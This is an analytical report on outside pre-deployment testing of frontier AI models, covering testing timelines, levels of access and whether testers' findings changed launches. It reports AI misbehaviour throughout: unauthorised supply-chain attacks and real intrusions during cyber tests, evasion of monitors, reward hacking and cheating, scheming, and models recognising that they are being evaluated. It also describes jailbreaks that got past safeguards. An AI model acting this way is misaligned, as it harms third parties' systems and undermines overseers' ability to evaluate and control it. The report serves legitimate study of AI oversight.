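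UK AISI probably did its GPT-6 Astra runs after the model launched on 3 September, although it had tested the model in other ways beforehand. The institute built its harder networks after reporting on Mythos Preview in April, and Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. If work began only after that report, the network would not have been ready until about the second week of September.

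According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra after UK AISI's tests, with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. The statement describes only the order of events, though readers could take it to mean that the tests led to the safeguards. The tested version had no safeguards against cyber misuse, so any safeguards at launch would have been tighter.

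The vetting also predates the November test. Before GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first, then extend it through Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it again reserved a more permissive version for approved Daybreak users. OpenAI may have adjusted the details after the test, but the general approach was already at least two months old.

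A simpler explanation for the lack of a visible response is that OpenAI already believed what the test showed. On 7 August, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra was at the "critical" level of cyber capability. It confirmed that rating when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same one in November. A model can reach this level either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws or, when given only a general goal, by carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a hardened target.

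UK AISI concluded that Zero Energy supported the rating, particularly on the second criterion. The setup error weakens that support somewhat, because the models did not have to complete the first stage of the attack unaided. But "critical" is the top level of OpenAI's framework and already triggers its strictest requirements, so even perfect evidence for the rating would not have required OpenAI to do more. Only evidence that the rating was wrong or that the safeguards failed could have changed OpenAI's plans, and the test could not show whether the safeguards failed because UK AISI had switched them off.

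Tests of GPT-6 Astra by the firm Irregular are a similar case. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in a test of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of complete attacks, its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category. These figures are outside evidence that OpenAI was right to expect a large jump, but OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards because of its own tests.

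### The unsanctioned attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations before the launch, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people's systems rely on. This finding is harder to explain as a confirmation than UK AISI's other major finding on the model.

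OpenAI described the model's behaviour much more favourably in its launch-day system card. It wrote that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and doing only what it was authorised to do. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour.

Both findings can be true, because a model can behave better than its predecessor in ordinary programming and worse in the situations that UK AISI created. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the card that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting. The change log does not link that revision to UK AISI or any other outsider.

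OpenAI relied mainly on monitoring to protect against unauthorised actions. Starting with GPT-6 Astra, it checked for misbehaviour whenever a customer's copy of the model used tools, using a system modelled on its internal one. This may catch some of what UK AISI saw. However, OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to, and that the model's written reasoning revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI took this trend seriously but wrote that its alignment tests made it confident in releasing the model widely.

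OpenAI had added relevant monitoring by launch, but for its own reasons. Its experience using the model internally had shaped the safeguards, and it had tightened its controls after an incident earlier in the year in which its models, though not GPT-6 Astra, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody has said publicly whether UK AISI's simulations affected the monitoring, or whether the monitoring would have stopped the attacks.

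### Two companies, similar results, different launches

A developer may also release a model with a worrying capability because it judges its safeguards good enough. UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview at cyberattacks and was only the second model to complete the institute's earlier company network test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that this network had no active defences either.

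Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it thought nobody had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available the same month, with safeguards against cyber misuse. It had changed those safeguards after UK AISI broke them, but the finding about the model's capability did not lead it to restrict access as Anthropic had.

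One company may have been too cautious or the other not cautious enough. Their models may also have differed in ways the network test did not measure, such as the exploit writing that had worried Anthropic most. Either way, a capability score did not determine how a company released its model, even when the same institute ran the same test on both models.

### A finding that did change GPT-6.2 Astra

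OpenAI did respond to a different tester, SecureBio, before the November launch. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio tested whether the model would help someone evade this screening. OpenAI's biological classifiers were switched off, so refusals depended on the model's own training. The model refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio had tested before release had refused all of them. Sometimes the new model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped, which could still teach the user a method that works on dangerous sequences.

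On 6 November OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request with the classifiers still off. Versions with the full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so ordinary customers would not have encountered the flaw at launch. The flaw still mattered because an attacker might get past the classifiers, or OpenAI might switch them off for trusted users. SecureBio saw the original flaw and retested the update itself, which puts the change at level 3.

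SecureBio's capability results, by contrast, led to no reported change. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. But its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored only about three points lower and had done better on two other biology tests. SecureBio saw no distinct step up in biological capability, and OpenAI was already applying strict biological safeguards.

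The refusal problem was easier to act on than the Zero Energy result. SecureBio identified it 18 days before the public launch, and it was a specific behaviour that had worsened since earlier models. UK AISI finished its test four days before launch and found a general ability that OpenAI could not remove without making the model worse at legitimate security work.

### Why no change was visible

There are six possible reasons why a published finding leads to no visible change:

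- **Below the threshold.** The result was not serious enough to require action under the developer's own rules.
- **Already known.** The developer had found the same thing itself and had planned for it.
- **Safeguards judged sufficient.** The developer accepted the finding but thought its existing protections would contain the danger.
- **Too late.** The tester finished after the launch, or too close to it.
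- **Undisclosed.** The developer made a change and did not publish it.
- **Disagreement.** The developer did not accept the finding.

Developers rarely say which reason applied, so most of the explanations below are inferences from what they published and when.

| Case | Kind of result | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, capabilities | Reassuring | Below the threshold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jailbreaks | Worrying | Below the threshold, because Anthropic judged the model's capabilities too limited |
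| o1, joint institute test | Mostly reassuring | Below the threshold |
| o1, scheming | Worrying | Probably below the threshold, since Apollo thought catastrophe unlikely |
| o3, reward hacking | Worrying | Already known |
| GPT-5, autonomy | Reassuring | Below the threshold |
| GPT-5.5, cyber capability | Worrying | Safeguards judged sufficient |
| GPT-6 Astra, unsanctioned attacks | Worrying | Unclear; perhaps safeguards judged sufficient |
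| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | Worrying | Already known, and probably too late |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | Worrying | Already known |

Findings published after a launch may still have come early enough to affect it. The two institutes gave OpenAI their o1 results before the launch and published them afterwards. UK AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch and published its results two weeks after. In both cases the developer could have acted on results that the public had not yet seen.

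None of the ten cases can be confidently classified as "undisclosed", because an unreported change looks the same as no change. In the SecureBio case, for example, someone who tested only the later versions of GPT-6.2 Astra would have seen them refuse every request to evade DNA screening, and would have had no reason to suspect that an earlier version had complied with almost all of them. There is some evidence against a hidden change to GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's president reportedly said that government testers had asked for no changes.

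Open disagreement between developers and outside testers is also rare. OpenAI and UK AISI reached different conclusions about how well GPT-6 Astra respects limits on its authority, but they tested it in different situations, and OpenAI has not publicly disputed the institute's results. Anthropic came closer to open disagreement when it called Apollo's scenarios for Claude Opus 4 artificial, though it agreed with much of the assessment and retrained the model.

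The likely reasons for launching despite worrying results are not equally good. OpenAI had rated the Astra models "critical" and strengthened its safeguards before UK AISI's Zero Energy report appeared, so its decision to do nothing further is easy to defend if those safeguards work. OpenAI also knew that its reasoning models cheated, but it released o3, which still cheated in nearly a third of attempts at METR's research tasks. Already knowing about a problem is a good reason to launch only if the developer has also done something about it.

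## What do Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers disclose?

Nearly all the changes described so far come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers disclose less about outside testing, and none appears to have publicly attributed a specific safeguard, delay or restriction to an external tester's finding. Google and Meta use some of the same testers as OpenAI and Anthropic, so at least part of the difference may be in what each company publishes.

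### Gemini 1.5 and the late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google began working with a small set of outside groups on Gemini 1.0 in 2023. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it gave outside groups several weeks of access to a February 2024 checkpoint and let them turn the safety filters down or off. The groups regularly presented their work to Google's staff, who suggested what to examine next.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. On 2 April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini explained the missing card by calling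 the release "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. People could already use the model, so the information was just as relevant.

The card Google published on 16 April did not mention external testing. Twelve days later Google added a mention of "third party external testers" but did not identify them. It had also not answered Fortune's direct questions about UK AISI's involvement. An AI governance expert criticised the card as meagre, and Google told Fortune that it would publish a more complete safety report once per model family. UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking AI safety commitments (MLex, *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*). When asked in July whether Google had kept its Seoul promises, a minister replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, according to Parallel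 Parliament's *Google* (2025).

The Winter 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers' safety practices, gives more details. Google's testers included civil society groups and companies, which Google still did not name. Their tests covered cyberattacks, weapons, autonomous systems and risks to society, and at least one tester had access for three to five weeks. They tested a version called "Preview 05-06", a name that suggests 6 May. Those tests came too late to affect the March release, although Google may have arranged others earlier.

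The testers chose their own methods, but Google's staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. Google could therefore rate a flaw as minor when a tester considered it serious, without readers learning of the disagreement.

### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google published its safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro alongside the model in November 2025. Mowshowitz complained on his blog, thezvi, that Google still had not named its external testers. He argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts at release, even if their full reports took longer.

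In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts that had tested its models, including Gemini 3. UK AISI also had early access to Gemini 3, according to a parliamentary question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists the same three organisations as testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tested, among other things, whether the model might sabotage the development of its successor and whether it could contribute to radicalisation. Google concluded that the model had reached its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks but not the more serious "critical capability level". The index lists external testing as part of the evidence for that conclusion, but doesn't give any tester's result. Google told the institute that it publishes high-level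 summaries of outside tests and has the final say over their content.

In assessing biological risk, Google also drew on a laboratory trial that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier model, along with other AI systems. Panoplia Laboratories randomly assigned novices to work with AI help or with only the internet, to see whether AI made them better at practical tasks relevant to a biological threat. Written tests measure such skills poorly because much laboratory skill is hard to put into words. The index does not link the trial to a new safeguard.

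On 30 September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The restriction could just as easily have resulted from Google's own tests as from an outsider's. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Each section is about a page long, in a report of more than 90 pages.

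Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves Google free to decide how much outsiders contribute. Such wording is common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They concluded that vague commitments often make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

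### Who tested the other developers' models

The summer 2026 index covers nine companies. The table shows its findings for Google and five others.

| Developer and model | Outside testers before release | Deepest access given |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Model with safety filters off |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and five others | Helpful-only model |
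| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not specified | Not specified |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No public mention | – |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | None commissioned, according to the company | – |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No public mention | – |

A model with its filters off can still refuse a harmful request because of its training, whereas a helpful-only model will usually try to answer. Meta's testers were therefore better able than Google's to measure the most a model could do.

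Meta's disclosure has improved most. The institute found no mention of outside testing before release for Llama 4 in 2025. For Muse Spark, Meta named eight outside organisations, which finished testing before the model was widely used inside the company. By contrast, OpenAI told the institute that outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended only after broad internal use had begun.

Meta concluded that Muse Spark reached its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Several of the outside organisations helped Meta design biological tests or interpret the results, so they may have influenced that conclusion. But the Future of Life Institute does not report any safeguard that Meta added or rebuilt because of them. Meta also did not specify whether they could publish independently. The index lists only one outside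 tester for Claude Opus 4.7, UK AISI, so the number of testers a company names is a poor guide to how well it documents their effect.

In August 2026, Meta disclosed an accident during testing by Irregular, an outside firm. A configuration error let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a vulnerability in an outside service, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The disclosure confirms that Irregular was testing Meta's models, but it doesn't show that Meta changed a model because of the results.

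xAI told the institute in 2025 that it had commissioned external tests of Grok 4. By its account, testers received a helpful-only model, at least one had more than five weeks with it, and they could publish after a company review. That was longer than the two to three weeks OpenAI reported for GPT-5. But xAI did not name the testers, so nobody outside could ask them to confirm the arrangement. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) also refers to third-party cybersecurity testing without naming the tester. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported that the model was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor, but its card did not specify any outside testing.

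### DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot

The institute found no public mention of external testing before release for DeepSeek's R1 or V4, or for the two Alibaba models it examined. It did not assess Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. The omission matters because, according to Anthropic, Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had found with Claude Fable 5.

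Z.ai's answers changed between the two editions. In 2025 it reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a body under a Chinese government ministry, had helped evaluate "general safety issues". It had also given outsiders a helpful-only model without usage limits and let them publish without approval. In 2026 it told the institute that it had commissioned no external testing of GLM 5 before release. Z.ai may have stopped using outside testers, or it may not have counted work with a government body as "commissioned" testing.

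Chinese developers also work under different rules. China requires security assessments before some AI services are deployed, but no binding national rule specifically addresses the severe risks that frontier testers look for. The institute cautions that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary safety commitments partly because regulators expect different things of them. A Chinese model could therefore have undergone an official assessment even if the table doesn't list it as externally tested, though that assessment might have focused on prohibited content rather than, say, help with a biological weapon.

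### Why open weights raise the stakes

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have released the weights of leading models, as Meta did with Llama 4. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training.

As with gpt-oss, the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. It also can't patch those copies or add a classifier to them, which are the remedies that OpenAI used for ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic used for Fable 5. It can train refusals into the model before release, but users can remove them with further training.

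Testing an open-weight model before release therefore has to include what an attacker could turn it into, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. If the result is worrying, the developer can train the model differently, delay it or keep the weights private. After release, the developer can only use a new finding to warn users or improve the next model.

Open weights also help testers. After release, any researcher can examine the model without the developer's permission and publish the results, so secrecy is less of an obstacle. But by then the most useful remedies are no longer available.

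Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told MPs in July 2026 that the UK had no statutory power over the capable models that Chinese developers release openly (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He said the UK therefore could not rely on testing alone and had to make society more resilient. Earlier in the session, he had praised open-source software for letting people without much money help shape technology.

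### Which companies give UK AISI early access?

Narayan told MPs in May 2026 that UK AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have "engaged with all the frontier companies" before deployment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). "Engaged" could mean anything from a meeting to a full set of tests. In July he said more specifically that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access to their closed models before release, and that it had evaluated all their recent core frontier models. He did not include Meta or xAI.

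UK AISI may still have tested their models. In January, an MP asked whether it had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, and Narayan replied that the government did not give a running commentary. He gave the same answer in March to a question about Grok, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, 2026). xAI signed an agreement with CAISI in May 2026, which gives it a formal route to government testing in the United States.

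The July testimony was out of date by 9 September, when Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI. A company's earlier cooperation therefore does not establish that UK AISI tested a particular release.

### What silence allows one to infer

Developers may have made changes that they did not report. In an undated answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government said that UK AISI had tested over 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that its findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". Those changes may include fixes to Google's models, but the passage does not link any change to a particular company, so it is too general to place a Google model on the evidence scale.

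The absence of a reported change is stronger evidence that nothing changed when a developer usually reports its changes. As an invented example, suppose that outside testing leads to a change in half of all launches. If a company reports nine in ten of its changes, a launch with no reported change has only about a 9% chance of containing an unreported one. If it reports one in ten, the chance is about 47%, almost the same as the 50% rate of changes across all launches. Google, Meta and xAI seem closer to the second case, since they appear never to have credited a specific change to an outside tester.

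By the same reasoning, there are no grounds for assuming that hidden changes occurred. It isn't known whether anyone outside DeepSeek or Alibaba tested their models at all. Z.ai's answer about GLM 5 is more informative than silence, because testing that it never commissioned can't have changed the model. An official assessment or an unpaid tester still might have led to changes.

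## Do testers get enough time and access to affect a launch?

Testers' findings can affect a launch only if they arrive before it. OpenAI, Anthropic and their testers have disclosed how long at least one outside tester had with each of the eleven models below. The periods range from three working days to about four weeks. In five of the seven cases with usable dates, the tester finished or reported its first results less than a week before the launch.

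### Disclosed access periods

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, compiled most of these figures from system cards and testers' reports, using Claude for the research and spot-checking the results. A few may therefore contain mistakes. The figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.6 match METR's report and Anthropic's system card, and those for GPT-6.2 Astra come from accounts of the SecureBio and UK AISI tests.

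| Model and launch | Tester | Time disclosed | Time left before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 3 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Not stated |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Not stated |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | About three weeks | Not stated |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | First access four weeks before launch | 6 days |
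| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | First access 7 days before launch | Not stated |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 5 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 3 or 4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 14 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | First access 22 days before launch | 18 days |
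| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | UK AISI | 4 days | 4 days |

OpenAI gave the testing period for o3 as 15 days, and METR gave it as three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. Other testers of the same model may have had more or less time. CAISI, for instance, had a one-week window for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Many developers don't disclose a testing period, so the periods in the table may not be typical of the industry.

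The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 business days for testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, uses the same number only for "substantially novel systems", which testers "often" need that long to assess.

The recommended period is 20 business days, or four calendar weeks. Only GPT-5 reached it, and only if one counts every working day between METR's first access and the launch. METR's evaluation took three of those four weeks. SecureBio first received GPT-6.2 Astra 16 business days before launch. UK AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the recommended period.

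These shortfalls are not necessarily breaches. The first four models in the table came out before the code, and the wording of both documents allows shorter tests, especially of a minor update. The US executive order of June 2026 allows the government at most 30 days of early access. The European figure is about the same length, but it is a minimum.

A few days can be enough to find a flaw in a safeguard, because testers need only one successful attack to show that it exists. UK AISI's experts developed their jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and SecureBio reported after four days that GPT-6.2 Astra had failed to refuse dangerous requests.

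Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability takes longer than showing that it has one, because a low score may only mean that the tester hasn't found the best way to use the model. After short tests of o1-preview and o1-mini, METR reported that neither had outperformed the best public model it had evaluated, but that it could not "confidently upper-bound" their abilities. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. They usually lack time to design new tests, build the software a model needs to perform at its best, or rerun tests that failed.

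UK AISI normally allows one to two weeks even for its quickest tier of testing, which is mostly automated. It had three working days to test Opus 4.6 and covered a limited number of scenarios, all about sabotage of AI safety research.

### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published an unusually detailed timeline of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, showing how quickly a two-week test can shrink.

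| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR gets access to the model's written reasoning and sends OpenAI a list of questions |
| 7 | METR receives another checkpoint |
| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 | OpenAI tells METR that the checkpoint of 7 November is final |
| 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests |
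| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| 19 | OpenAI launches the model and METR publishes its report |

METR collected its main results after the warning on 12 November, so they come from at most a week of testing. It sent OpenAI the preliminary report two days after the warning, which left five days, including a weekend, before the launch.

METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, so OpenAI had nothing urgent to fix. If the result had been alarming, OpenAI could still have restricted access or fixed the product quickly, as it did when it repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day.

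Retraining takes longer. A year later, OpenAI took seven days after SecureBio's preliminary findings to supply a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refused the dangerous requests. At the same pace, a retrained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been ready two days after the model's launch, not counting time to retest it. METR shared its preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025 and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so a retrained version would have been a day late.

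Testers can gain time by reporting a problem as soon as they see it, as SecureBio did, instead of waiting for a full draft. The developer can also postpone the launch, so the number of days left matters only because companies usually keep to their launch dates.

### What testers miss with limited access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, or lets the tester train the model further. With white-box access, the tester can examine and change any of the internals. Developers often allow only black-box access, and no tester can try more than a tiny share of possible prompts, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden.

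Which version testers get matters as much as how deeply they can test it. In their joint report on o1, US AISI (later CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) warned that an updated version of the model might yield different findings. METR, too, tested an earlier checkpoint during its week with GPT-4.5. Results from an early version can overstate or understate the released model's risks, because the early version may behave worse, as Claude Opus 4's did in some of Apollo's tests, or be less capable, as GPT-4's was when the Alignment Research Center tested it.

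Testers who start earlier get more time but probably a less finished model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a model tested 20 business days before launch may differ too much from the one the developer deploys. Anthropic had the same difficulty with Opus 4.6. It ran its own slower tests (biology red teaming and trials with human participants) on an earlier snapshot, then used automated tests to check that the released model had comparable abilities. One solution is to begin early and repeat a few tests at the end. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later found that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model.

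Testers also need versions with fewer safeguards. By default, OpenAI gives them models that are public or ready for release, and it provides helpful-only models or non-public information when an evaluation requires them. SecureBio could see the problem with GPT-6.2 Astra only because OpenAI had switched off the biological classifiers.

Testing a model can't settle some questions, however long the tester has. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR needed to know whether OpenAI had trained the model in a way that might teach it to hide its reasoning. OpenAI replied that it had applied no direct pressure of that kind and knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results. METR treated these statements as true without verifying them. Testers who attack safeguards find information about them just as useful, as UK AISI did in its work on ChatGPT Agent.

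Access has improved since the o1 tests. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better methods had made the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). This would still count as black-box access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, because METR could not inspect the model's internals.

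Even with better access, METR could not obtain a robust measurement because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also warned that future models might seem better behaved only because they had become better at evading monitoring. METR thought traditional pre-deployment testing could not rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Embedded assessments are an attempt to provide this by giving outsiders access similar to an employee's.

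### Why Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

Apollo found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, according to a summary it co-wrote for the system card. But the model often remarked that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act in ordinary use. Apollo thought that learning much more would require substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and stated that its work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

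Limited time and the model's awareness of being tested both contributed to this outcome. Twelve days might have been enough with a familiar model and a suitable set of tests. But the existing tests had stopped working well, and Apollo would have had to design new ones, which Charnock and colleagues say short testing periods prevent. Neither company has said whether Apollo asked for more time or whether Anthropic considered delaying the launch.

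By contrast, UK AISI found that the same model, Opus 4.6, mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the model which of two conversations was an evaluation, it answered correctly 80% of the time, more often than its predecessors. A model is harder to assess if it recognises tests without saying so, which makes Apollo's decision to give no verdict seem sensible.

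Anthropic published Apollo's statement instead of using the preliminary tests to claim that the model had passed. It also launched the model without the independent scheming assessment it had sought.

### Accidents during cyber tests in summer 2026

In late July 2026, AI models in two sets of outside cyber tests took actions on real systems that the testers had not authorised. UK AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. According to OpenAI, the other two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

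UK AISI had told the models which simulated networks they could attack, but not how they could use the open internet. It noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began, stopped the related tests and contained the problem within about an hour. Irregular had meant to isolate its tests, but a configuration error like the one Meta disclosed connected them to the internet. An OpenAI model then treated a real website as part of the exercise and broke into it. Irregular paused the evaluations.

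Both developers responded by tightening control over external testing. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and strengthened containment and monitoring. OpenAI announced a review of how it approves risky tests, including those where testers request internet access or lowered safeguards, and of when testers should stop a test and report an incident.

These changes could make testing less informative, because the conditions that caused the accidents also made the tests realistic. If a developer insists on keeping its safeguards on or blocking internet access, testers learn less about what a capable attacker could do. Better isolation and closer monitoring needn't reduce what testers learn. The accidents didn't end such testing, since UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch on 3 September. Neither developer has said whether any model got less outside testing because of the pauses.

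### UK AISI loses early access

UK AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it to vetted partners on 1 September. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to provide the model, causing concern in the British government and at the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic.

Anthropic's reason for leaving UK AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1 is unclear. The model's restriction to selected US organisations may not explain it, because UK AISI tested Mythos 5, which was also limited to selected US organisations. The recent accident is another possible reason, although nobody has publicly linked it to the institute's exclusion.

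The accident also made an outside test of the new model more valuable. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. UK AISI had seen Mythos 5 misbehave only weeks earlier, so it was well placed to check the improvement, but it had no chance to do so before the release.

The institute's exclusion extended to more models later that month. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), citing Politico, reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies" and described it as existing policy for every new frontier model.

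The request was about the order of testing and was not a permanent ban. But if the US tests don't finish before the launch, the second tester cannot influence it.

Opus 5.5 had some independent testing, since METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation dated the day of the launch. But METR's tests measure autonomy, so they don't replace UK AISI's attacks on safeguards.

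By October the US government had reportedly changed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relayed a report in the Telegraph that developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Neither the government nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra the following month, a few days before its launch, which is consistent with the report.

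### Why access stays short

Developers rarely explain why a tester got a particular number of days. OpenAI has said that sensitive access, such as to helpful-only models, requires strict security measures. Charnock and colleagues give a fuller list of likely reasons, though this is their analysis, not the companies' account. Testers could leak trade secrets or weaknesses in the safeguards, staff would have to supervise them, and a longer evaluation could delay the release.

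Security is a better reason for limiting what testers can see than for limiting how long they have, because someone who intends to leak a secret can do it on the first day. The accidents in July give developers a stronger reason to control tests of hacking ability, but not to withhold documents or a model's written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions that other industries use, including temporary accounts, records of what each tester opens, and secure rooms for reading sensitive documents.

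Cost also limits external testing, and most of that cost is staff time. The company's staff have to set up secure access, answer testers' questions and sometimes build special versions of the model. OpenAI also offers to pay its assessors or subsidise their use of its models, while METR accepts free access but no payment. A dedicated contact person and standard terms would reduce the work, since the two sides would not have to negotiate each evaluation from scratch.

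Most of the short testing periods are probably due to developers being in a hurry, because they rush their own tests too. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it "under time pressure". Anthropic did not think this had created a significant risk, but warned that staff might accept code changes they did not fully understand. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on his blog thezvi, that the model's capabilities were advancing much faster than Anthropic's ability to maintain its formal testing procedures. Anthropic also wrote that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had worked at "fairly short notice".

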